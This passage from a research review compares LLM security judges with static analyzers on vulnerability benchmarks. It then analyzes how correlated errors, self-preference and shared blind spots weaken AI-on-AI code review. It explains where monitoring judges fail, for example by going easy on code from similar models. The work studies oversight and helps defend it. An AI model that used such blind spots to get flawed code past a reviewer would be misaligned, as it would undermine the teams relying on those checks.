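In the published averages, all three models have higher precision than any of the analyzers. This is because Gnieciak and Szandala calculated precision separately for each project and counted it as zero when a tool raised no alerts. SonarQube raised no alerts on four projects, so its average precision was 57%, although 13 of its 15 alerts were correct.

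The test suited the models in several ways. The prompt listed all six types of flaw to look for, and the projects were only about 3,100 to 5,300 characters long, so a model could read a whole project at once. The scoring also ignored line numbers, which all three models got wrong. Some of the models' false alarms, such as reports that a library was obsolete when the project used its latest version, came from outdated knowledge.

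GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, so reviewing a project this small would have cost roughly a cent or two.

### Large projects

The judges' advantage was much bigger in a test on large open-source projects. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. The judges were two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, with web search switched off. For the analyzers, they selected the standard rules for these types of flaw.

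| Filter | C and C++ flaws found | Java flaws found | Warnings | Warnings that matched a known flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 355 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 626 | 31% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 1,352 | 3% |
| SpotBugs | Not tested | 23 of 155 | 950 | 2% |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 2,174 | Under 1% |

The last column probably understates precision for every filter, because Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it didn't match the known flaw, even if it identified a different real flaw. The agents' recall may be lower on new code, because these flaws were already public and the models may have seen some of them in training.

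CodeQL found 14% of the flaws, well below the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured on GPT-4o's Python programs. One reason is that the standard rules don't describe the functions that large projects define for themselves. The agents had a similar problem. In C, a program has to release any memory it reserves, but one function reserved memory by calling `nlmsg_new` and returned early without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code both missed this leak. They had searched a file of more than 17,000 lines for the names of functions that reserve memory, but never identified `nlmsg_new` as one of them.

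Li and colleagues then gave the filters a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and tested them again on 50 memory leaks:

| Filter | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Codex | 34 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Claude Code | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

CodeQL improved the most but still found fewer leaks than either agent had found without the list. A team that already uses an analyzer could therefore gain a lot by describing its own functions to it, but would have to keep the list up to date.

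The study also covered five research tools that combine a model with a fixed analysis procedure, and most did worse than the general agents. One of them, RepoAudit, found only 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. How a judge searches a project can evidently matter as much as which model it uses.

### Warnings on current software

Testing the filters on known flaws is a limited way to measure false alarms, so Li and colleagues also ran them on current versions of 24 projects and parts of projects. Codex raised 44 warnings, of which 9 (20%) were false. Claude Code raised 131, of which 103 (79%) were false. CodeQL raised almost 6,900, and in a sample of these, 86% of the C and C++ warnings and 77% of the Java warnings were false.

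Most of CodeQL's warnings came from one multimedia project, where it raised 6,345 alerts about values that might be null, meaning they point to nothing. In 4,827 of these, the functions never return null when developers use them as intended, so the missing null check was harmless.

But CodeQL also found more real problems in this test. Its sample of 829 warnings contained about 125 real ones, compared with 35 from Codex and 28 from Claude Code. Most of the 125 were about missing null checks in two projects. An agent that reports only a few findings can have high precision and still miss many flaws.

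Codex seems to have been more accurate than Claude Code partly because it investigated more before reporting anything. It made 32 tool calls per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. In one false alarm, Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because a function could fail without releasing some memory. It had overlooked the function's caller, which releases that memory when the function fails.

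These results may be biased because Li and colleagues used Codex to decide which warnings were real, including its own. They checked 621 of its labels by hand and found that 94% were correct. Based on their sampling method, those 621 should include the labels for all 44 of Codex's own warnings, which makes the bias less of a concern.

The agents were faster on average than CodeQL but slower than Semgrep. Codex averaged 15 minutes and $5.38 per project, while Claude Code averaged 13 minutes and $9.67. CodeQL averaged 21 minutes and Semgrep less than one, and neither had model fees. Each scan looked for only one type of weakness, so a full security review by an agent would probably cost more.

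*RealVuln* also found a large gap between judges and analyzers on real code. It scores filters with F3, a version of F1 that gives recall much more weight than precision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7 out of 100, compared with 17.7 for Semgrep, the best rule-based tool. F3 contributes to this gap, since a filter with 90% precision but 20% recall would score only about 22. But an agent that used GPT-5.4 for elaborate threat modelling scored 8.4, below every rule-based tool, because it examined only three to five categories of threat in each project.

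### Code that assistants wrote

Few studies run both filters on AI-written code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* used CodeQL and GPT-4o to check 567 Python snippets from seven assistants, but for different weaknesses. CodeQL reported 559 vulnerabilities of six types and GPT-4o reported 436 of six other types, so the totals can't be used to compare the filters' accuracy. Nearly half of CodeQL's reports were for a web framework's debug mode being left on.

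The researchers gave GPT-4o the six weaknesses for which CodeQL had found nothing, which provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. CodeQL has rules for three of the six: SQL injection, rebuilding objects from untrusted data (CWE-502) and setting the wrong permissions (CWE-732). GPT-4o reported 80 cases of these three.

Some of the 80 reports are probably real flaws that CodeQL missed, perhaps because a snippet lacked the code that would supply a user's input. Others are probably false alarms. In discussing 51 reports of SQL injection, the paper mentions snippets that already used parameterized queries, the usual fix, but didn't also validate the input. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the 80 were correct.

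*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a study that used human labels. The researchers took 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from DevGPT, which collects code from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. They ran several static analyzers on the snippets, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. They gave those files to three models. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 56 vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44, or about 80% each.

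That figure measures the models' recall only on flaws that an analyzer had already found. The test would therefore include few flaws that analyzers rarely detect, such as missing permission checks. For the same reason, the study can't show which kind of filter is more accurate, but it does show that each model missed at least 10 flaws that an analyzer had caught.

The 48 vulnerable files also suggest that flaws may be rare in code written for developers' everyday requests. If each file was one snippet, about 2% of the code was vulnerable, although the true share is higher if the analyzers missed some flaws. False alarms would matter a lot at that rate. The models reported several possible types of vulnerability in one file that contained only a harmless line writing to an error log.

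### Flaws from a company's own records

A filter for new code has to find flaws in pull requests, often when their type isn't known in advance. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested this with confirmed vulnerabilities that Airbnb had already fixed. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had reported them.

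In one test, the judge reviewed 40 pull requests that had each introduced a flaw. In the other, it searched 49 versions of the code from just before a fix. In both tests, it could read other files but not the description of the flaw. The table shows the share of flaws that each model found, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and prompt | Pull requests | Repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
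| GPT-5.5, original prompt | 52.5% (38–67%) | 61.2% (47–74%) |
| GPT-5.5, tuned prompt | 57.5% (42–72%) | 67.3% (53–79%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, original prompt | 32.5% (20–48%) | 71.4% (58–82%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, tuned prompt | 30.0% (18–45%) | 69.4% (56–81%) |
| Opus 4.7, original prompt | 17.5% (9–32%) | 36.7% (25–51%) |
| Opus 4.7, tuned prompt | 17.5% (9–32%) | 44.9% (32–59%) |

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tuned the prompts using another model, which read descriptions of the flaws the judge had missed and suggested changes. They then tested the new prompts only on the same flaws, so the tuned results may overstate how well the judge would do on new code. The original prompts give a fairer estimate. Tuning made little difference, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

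With the original prompts, even the best model missed almost half of the flaws in pull requests. The repository results were better, but for that task the judge also received a list of modified files as a starting point, examples of vulnerable code, and instructions to audit thoroughly. The pull-request prompt asked it to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing theoretical problems.

Opus 4.7 often stopped too early, reporting no flaws in 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. Many of these were small changes, such as a different parameter or a new setting, which can remove a protection without looking dangerous.

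Sonnet 4.6 sometimes pointed out suspicious code without identifying the danger. In one case, it described a piece of code as unconventional, while GPT-5.5 identified that the same code let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. It reported nothing the three times it read a file that used an unsafe method to load YAML data, which could let an attacker run code on the server. To catch this flaw, a static rule would only have to match the call to the unsafe constructor.

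The study has no precision figures, because an unmatched finding could still be a real flaw that nobody had recorded. In one repository, Sonnet 4.6 missed the recorded leak of private messages but reported missing permission checks on five related endpoints in the same service. GPT-5.5 judged whether each finding, including its own, matched the recorded flaw, and the researchers didn't measure whether this favoured it. They ran no static analyzer on the same flaws, so the results don't show how many a cheaper filter would have caught.

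Other recent tests on real vulnerabilities have found similar limits. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 detected flaws in WordPress plugins 63% of the time, while none of the other five models exceeded 50%. Simple prompts that named the right type of vulnerability worked best, but the type usually isn't known in advance when filtering new code. *Antaeus* (2026) used 35 logic flaws that a judge could find only by understanding the wider project. The strongest existing method found 13, and a more structured pipeline with Opus 4.7 found 20 but raised more false alarms.

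### False alarms on code that developers have fixed

A judge can get high recall by flagging almost everything, so some tests show it the same function before and after a fix. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort initially tested only the vulnerable version of a function from the FreeBSD operating system. The function copied data from the network into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the data would fit. Eight small or inexpensive models all found the flaw.

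A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected function. Fort reran seven of the models on both versions, up to three times each. They found the original flaw every time, but most also flagged the fixed code:

| Model | Correct verdicts on the fixed function |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 |
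| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 |

The models' most common argument was that the length of the data could be negative and bypass the new check. But the program stores the length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative.

The test used a single function and didn't include any of the largest frontier models. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities. Fort founded AISLE, which builds AI security systems, and uses the results to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model.

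Fort tried more models, over 25 in all, including large ones, on a short Java program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but isn't. The program puts the word "safe", the user's text and the word "moresafe" in a list, in that order. It removes the first item and uses the second remaining one, so the query always contains "moresafe". Most of the models still reported an injection flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked the list incorrectly and concluded that the user's text reached the query, while the later Opus 4.6 got it right.

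*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) had already shown this problem on a larger scale. On PrimeVul, the benchmark it introduced, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did little better than chance at telling vulnerable C and C++ functions from their fixed versions.

Pinzger and colleagues tested newer models on 200 of PrimeVul's pairs. In their method, one agent lists suspicious statements in a function, then a second agent investigates each one. Both agents have access to the rest of the project. The method flags the function if the second agent confirms at least one suspicion.

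| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Pairs with both verdicts correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 54% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 42% | 23% | 23.5% |

Tossing a coin for each function would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Two of the models appear no better than chance on the first measure, but all of them did better on the second, getting both verdicts wrong in at most 13 of the 200 pairs. They usually gave both versions the same verdict, and Opus 5.5 flagged both in about half of the pairs.

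If 50 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable and these rates held, Opus 5.5 would flag 47 of the vulnerable functions and 513 of the secure ones. Its precision would be about 8%, the same as Semgrep's in the similar calculation for GPT-4o's Python code, although Semgrep would catch only 27 of the flaws.

As with Semgrep, the false-positive rate on everyday code is probably lower, because fixed functions still handle risky operations. Pinzger and colleagues also counted every alarm on a fixed function as false, even when it was about a different problem that might be real. They also tried a more lenient score, which counted an alarm on the fixed function as false only if it described the flaw that the developers had fixed, and which required a correct explanation of the flaw in the vulnerable version. Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of pairs right on that score.

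*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports lower rates, with frontier models wrongly flagging 15% to 46% of secure functions. The paper argues for models that specialize in security, and the specialized model it tested had the lowest rate, 9.7%. Even 15% would be high for a filter that blocks code automatically, since it would stop about one in seven secure functions.

Static analyzers can do even worse on C and C++. Pinzger and colleagues cite a comparison of five analyzers on 112 memory-safety bugs. CodeQL did best and found 31 of them, but only 0.24% of its reports matched a known bug.

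### How far older scores still hold

Recall scores measured on older models often understate how many flaws current models find. In the DevGPT study, the overall rate of finding and repairing flaws rose from about 50% with GPT-4o in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% with the models of September 2025.

The ability to recognize fixed code has improved more slowly. Before Pinzger and colleagues' study, the best comparable method on PrimeVul got 33.8% of pairs right, using GPT-4o with extra information about each function's structure. In the study, Opus 5.5 got 42% right and Sonnet 5.5 got 26%. The earlier method was tested on all 435 pairs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to assume that a newer model alone will solve the problem.

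The comparisons with static analyzers are also somewhat dated, since the newest models in them are GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Current judges probably have a larger lead in recall than those studies found. It is much less certain whether they also raise fewer false alarms than an analyzer on the same code.

### Which filter does better on which flaw

The table compares the filters by recall, except where it lists precision. Most of the counts come from Li and colleagues' set of known flaws in large projects, and some of the groups are small.

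| Type of flaw | Better filter | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection that follows a well-known pattern | Analyzer for precision, judge for recall | Rules were more precise in *RealVuln*. Claude Code found 5 of 11 command injection flaws, SpotBugs found 2 and CodeQL found none. |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Judge | Claude Code found 44 of 49 and Codex found 37. CodeQL and SpotBugs found 16 each. |
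| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Judge | Claude Code found 18 of 28, Codex found 14 and CodeQL found 1. |
| Memory and resource leaks (CWE-401 and CWE-772) | Judge | Claude Code found 85 of 100, Codex found 73 and CodeQL found 8. |
| Use of a null pointer (CWE-476) | Judge, by a smaller margin | Codex found 22 of 35 with 60 warnings. CodeQL found 12 with 1,110 warnings. |
| Calls to functions known to be dangerous | Probably the analyzer | GPT-5.5 read three files with unsafe YAML loading and reported nothing. A rule can match the call. |
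| Outdated libraries | Analyzer with a current list of versions | Models called current versions obsolete in Gnieciak and Szandala's test, and all three models missed vulnerable libraries at Airbnb. |
| Missing or faulty permission checks | Judge | Opus 5.5 found 5 or 6 of 7 access-control and authentication flaws, depending on how much reasoning it used. General rules rarely cover them. |
| Excessive use of memory or computing time | Neither | All three models consistently missed these flaws at Airbnb, and a general rule can't set the right limit for every application. |
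| Private data in a response | Neither, unless the team marks which fields are private | All three models missed these flaws at Airbnb, because the code alone didn't show which fields were confidential. |

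## How shared errors between models weaken a check

Most recall figures for judges come from flaws in code that people wrote. When a judge reviews an assistant's code, the number of flaws that get through depends on how many the assistant writes and what share of those the judge misses. That share can be well above the judge's average miss rate if both models have trouble with the same kinds of flaws.

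### Miss rates on one assistant's flaws

Suppose that half of an assistant's tasks involve database queries and half involve permission checks, with these invented rates:

| Task | Assistant writes a flaw | Judge misses such a flaw | Tasks that end in an undetected flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database query | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Permission check | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 9% |

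In every 100 tasks, this assistant writes 20 flaws and the judge misses 9 of them, a miss rate of 45%. A test with equal numbers of the two kinds of flaw would put the judge's miss rate at 30%. Multiplying that 30% by the assistant's 20% flaw rate would predict undetected flaws in 6% of tasks, but the true figure is 9%.

A *shared blind spot* is a type of flaw that one model tends to write and the judge misses more often than its overall accuracy would predict. Missing permission checks may be one, but the table doesn't show that the problem is specific to this pair of models. Every judge might miss half of these flaws, whoever wrote the code.

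A researcher can test whether a judge shares a coding assistant's blind spots by comparing how often it misses the assistant's flaws with how often it misses flaws of the same type in similar code from other sources. If the judge misses 50% of faulty permission checks in both groups, that type of flaw is hard for it regardless of who wrote the code. If it misses 50% of the assistant's but only 35% of the others, the two models share a blind spot, and a judge from a different model family might do better. A shared blind spot could also arise if both models had wrongly learned that some library function neutralizes user input. The assistant would then use the function unsafely, and the judge would approve the code.

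### Self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text over equally good text by others, would also make it too lenient towards its own code. A judge with a blind spot, however, would miss the same flaw in code by another author, so hiding who wrote the code wouldn't help.

Self-preference is easy to overestimate. A model may give its own answers higher scores because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with separate judgments of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may also prefer its own wrong answer to a correct one just because it can't tell which is right, since it has already failed the question once. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again.

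Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. One of the nine datasets consists of short programming tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B showed the largest remaining effect on it among the 11 models. It gave its own failing programs an average 25.8% chance of being the better answer, only 10.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' failing programs. All of the judges in the study are now old models.

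For a filter, the part of the effect that disappeared is at least as worrying as the part that remained, because judges often gave substantial credit to wrong answers on questions they had failed themselves, whoever wrote the answers. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, although Roytburg and colleagues weren't trying to measure one.

Labels can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when the judge didn't know who had made a selection. Telling the judge that a selection was its own raised the score, and telling it that the selection was someone else's lowered it, even when the label was false. The task didn't involve code, but leaving the author out of a security judge's prompt is an easy precaution. It isn't possible when an assistant reviews code in the same session where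 it wrote the code.

### The joint miss rate of two reviewers

A second reviewer helps only with flaws that the first one misses. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two reviewers' miss rates on the same set of flaws. If their misses were independent, a share m₁m₂ of the flaws would get past both.

To allow for dependence, let E₁ be 1 when the first reviewer misses a flaw and 0 when it doesn't, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the joint miss rate minus m₁m₂. Their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)). Rearranging gives:

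joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the same formula for two models that both accept a false claim. They measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those values to two imaginary code reviewers.

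| First miss rate | Second miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 30% | 0 | 12% |
| 40% | 30% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 0.26 | 18% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.36 | 15% |

When the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.36, the second reviewer misses half of the flaws that got past the first (20 out of 40), even though it misses only 30% of flaws overall. Replacing it with a less similar reviewer that has the same miss rate lowers the share of flaws that both reviewers miss by about two percentage points. Replacing it with a better reviewer that is just as similar lowers that share by five points. For a less similar reviewer with the same miss rate to match that, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.14.

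This comparison assumes that the better reviewer's misses are no more correlated with the first reviewer's than the less similar reviewer's are. If they are more correlated, some of the gain disappears, but the better reviewer keeps an advantage until the correlation reaches about 0.50.

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, which is 30% in the first three rows. It can fall below 12% if the correlation is negative, meaning each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses.

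### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

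Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But agreement also depended on the pair of models. It was higher for models that shared a company or architecture, and for accurate models even when they shared neither.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used as the correlation in the formula. Two security judges that both miss a flaw always give the same wrong verdict, "secure", so the relevant figure for them is how often both miss the same flaw.

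Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language-model judges mark free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice form of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge can therefore be too lenient towards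 another company's model if the two make similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. After adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty probably isn't the main reason, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

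### Fewer mistakes, but more of them shared

Capable models' mistakes can be more correlated without the models sharing more mistakes, because they make fewer in total. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives recent figures for judges that picked the better of two answers. The frontier group was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the other group was five small open-weight models. The last column applies the joint miss formula to each group's average error rate and correlation.

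| Judges | Dataset | Error rate | Correlation | Two judges both wrong (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | RewardBench | 8% | 0.56 | 5% |
| Small open-weight | RewardBench | 34% | 0.20 | 16% |
| Frontier | PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% | 0.60 | 21% |
| Small open-weight | PKU-SafeRLHF | 35% | 0.29 | 19% |

On RewardBench, the frontier judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two of them would still share far fewer errors than two small models, because each was wrong so rarely. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and the stronger correlation between their errors cancelled out that advantage.

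If frontier judges tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, this will weaken the check most for the types of flaw they already find hard to detect. They will jointly miss few of the flaws that each almost always catches, even if their errors are strongly correlated.

### Choosing a judge from another family

A common precaution is to have a model from a different company or family check the assistant's work. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models from five families. The models judged fixed claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The main comparison used probes rather than the models' written answers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

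| | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of errors, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both types of probe but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. Part of the reason is that two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixing look worse. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy, but mixing families still reduced shared errors by no more than about one percentage point.

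Individual pairs varied much more, with the share of false claims accepted by both models ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A team would therefore learn more from testing particular pairs than from checking which company made each model.

Hossain and colleagues found even less benefit from changing provider. On RewardBench, frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges.

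Judges' errors were less correlated when their capabilities differed greatly. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge. With average error rates of 11% and 34%, both would be wrong about 5% of the time, roughly the same as two frontier judges. A better judge is therefore not always more useful as a second reviewer than a less similar one. In security review, though, the small judge would probably also raise many more false alarms.

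### Adding more judges

Monperrus's proposal to require approval from several agents depends on their mistakes being fairly independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

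Kohli summarizes the dependence as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 give about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many questions on which they disagreed. Even after an adjustment for this disagreement, the judges did worse than independent judges would have. The disagreement explained only 7% of the gap in the main analysis.

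Pairwise correlations aren't enough to calculate how often three or more reviewers will all fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. The second figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 17 problems. The paper also tested models on coding tasks, scored by running the programs. All the models failed on the same 7.9% of tasks, which suggests that shared failures also occur in programming, but these tasks tested whether models could write working code, not whether they could notice a vulnerability.

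### From questions to code

None of these experiments measured how often two models miss the same vulnerability. Multiple-choice questions and short claims specify exactly what a model should assess, but a security judge has to find the relevant lines itself and may need to search other files. Two judges could miss the same flaw because neither opened the right file, or one could find it because it happened to search differently.

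The correlations from Kim, Hossain and Kohli also cover all kinds of errors, while the joint miss formula needs the correlation of misses on vulnerable code alone. Gorbett and colleagues' test is closer, because accepting a false claim resembles accepting that vulnerable code is secure. But the claims came from existing datasets and weren't written by a model, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model checks text generated by another. The values of 0.36 and 0.26 therefore illustrate the formula but aren't estimates for code review.

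### An analyzer and a judge

The same formula applies when one reviewer is a static analyzer. The analyzer and the judge miss flaws for different reasons, so their misses may be less correlated than those of two language models, or even negatively correlated.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, studied a related problem, in which several teams build the same program separately so that one version can work when another fails. Earlier work had shown that such versions tend to fail together because some inputs are harder for every team. Littlewood and Miller showed that using different development methods reduces this tendency and could, in theory, make joint failures rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently.

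*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the argument to finding faults. Each method has some chance of missing each fault. The rate at which two methods both miss a fault is the product of their chances, averaged over all faults, which equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their chances. Using the same method twice can never miss fewer faults than independence would predict, because a fault missed the first time is probably one that is hard for that method to detect. Two different methods can miss fewer than independence would predict if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other.

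An experiment on railway signalling software illustrated this. One group of 27 students read the code and another of 36 tested it, both looking for eight planted faults in each of two programs.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average miss rate, reading | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Average miss rate, testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Both miss, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Both miss, calculated fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |
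| Two readers both miss, calculated fault by fault | 23.5% | 25.3% |

In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. Differences like these brought the joint miss rate below the value expected if the two methods' misses were independent. In the first program, the same two methods had a joint miss rate slightly above that value. The correlation therefore depends on the faults as well as the methods, and with only eight faults per program, either result could be partly due to chance.

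Analyzers are probably better at finding known dangerous calls, and judges at finding missing permission checks. But some flaws, such as private data in a response, are hard for both. If an assistant mostly writes flaws of that kind, the analyzer and the judge could have strongly correlated misses even though they work in completely different ways.

Suppose an analyzer misses 60% of flaws and a judge misses 30%. Together they would miss 18% if their misses were independent, about 14% if the correlation between their misses were −0.2, and about 26% if it were 0.36. In the last case, adding the analyzer to the judge would reduce the share of missed flaws only from 30% to about 26%.

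*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that different judges make errors independently. It compares how language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge, grade work against a rubric. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one decision model made confidently. Possible explanations include similar training and unwritten conventions that neither kind of judge knew, but the data can't separate them.

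A direct comparison on code needs flaws that each filter catches and the other misses. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* includes a small test on four WordPress plugins with known flaws. The free edition of Semgrep found none of the four, while the language-model method found three. The paper suggests that models can complement static analysis, and here the model did find flaws that Semgrep missed. However, adding Semgrep to the model would not have lowered the miss rate on these four flaws.

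The way a team connects the two filters can also change how correlated their errors are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that in many combined systems, the model reads the analyzer's results as part of its evidence. A clean report may make the judge's review less thorough, so the judge could miss the same vulnerabilities the analyzer missed.

A team can measure the joint miss rate without calculating a correlation by running each filter separately on programs the assistant wrote that have known vulnerabilities, then counting the flaws that both miss. If both miss 40 flaws out of 200, the joint miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%. That interval excludes the 12% expected if filters with miss rates of 40% and 30% erred independently, but it is far too wide to detect the two-point gain from a less similar judge.

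## Whether models miss flaws in their own code

If a model has a blind spot for its own mistakes, it should miss more flaws in its own code than in similar code by other models. Monperrus describes this as a risk when one model family both writes and reviews code. Only a few studies have tested this on code, and most used old models and small numbers of programs. They provide little evidence that models are much worse at judging their own code, but they can't rule out a modest effect.

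### Early tests on insecure code

*How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (Gong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) is an early source of the claim that models miss flaws in their own code. Four models completed 121 Python tasks, each prone to a particular weakness, and 76% of the programs contained that weakness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then tried to repair every vulnerable program, using prompts that named the weakness. The table shows how many they repaired on the first attempt.

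| Code written by | Repaired by GPT-3.5 | Repaired by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 of 92 (30%) | 56 of 92 (61%) |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 91 (33%) | 50 of 91 (55%) |
| Code Llama | 31 of 91 (34%) | 58 of 91 (64%) |
| CodeGeeX2 | 34 of 95 (36%) | 56 of 95 (59%) |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both repaired their own code less successfully than any other model's code, which Gong and colleagues call a self-repair blind spot. They suggest that a model sticks to the programming patterns it learned in training. But the gaps are small. GPT-4 would have matched its success rate on the other models' code by repairing six more of its own programs, and GPT-3.5 by repairing four more. Neither gap is statistically significant. If authorship made no difference, both models would still do worst on their own code about one time in 16.

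GPT-4's result reversed when it had more attempts. Gong and colleagues gave each model up to five attempts on 67 of the tasks, with alerts from CodeQL and Bandit after each attempt. GPT-4 repaired 85.5% of its own flagged programs and 77.4% of GPT-3.5's.

A filter has to detect flaws but not repair them. When Gong and colleagues asked only whether a program contained the named weakness, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did worst on its own code. GPT-3.5 correctly judged 48% of its own programs and 40% to 43% of other models' programs. GPT-4 correctly judged 74% of its own and 72% to 77% of other models'.

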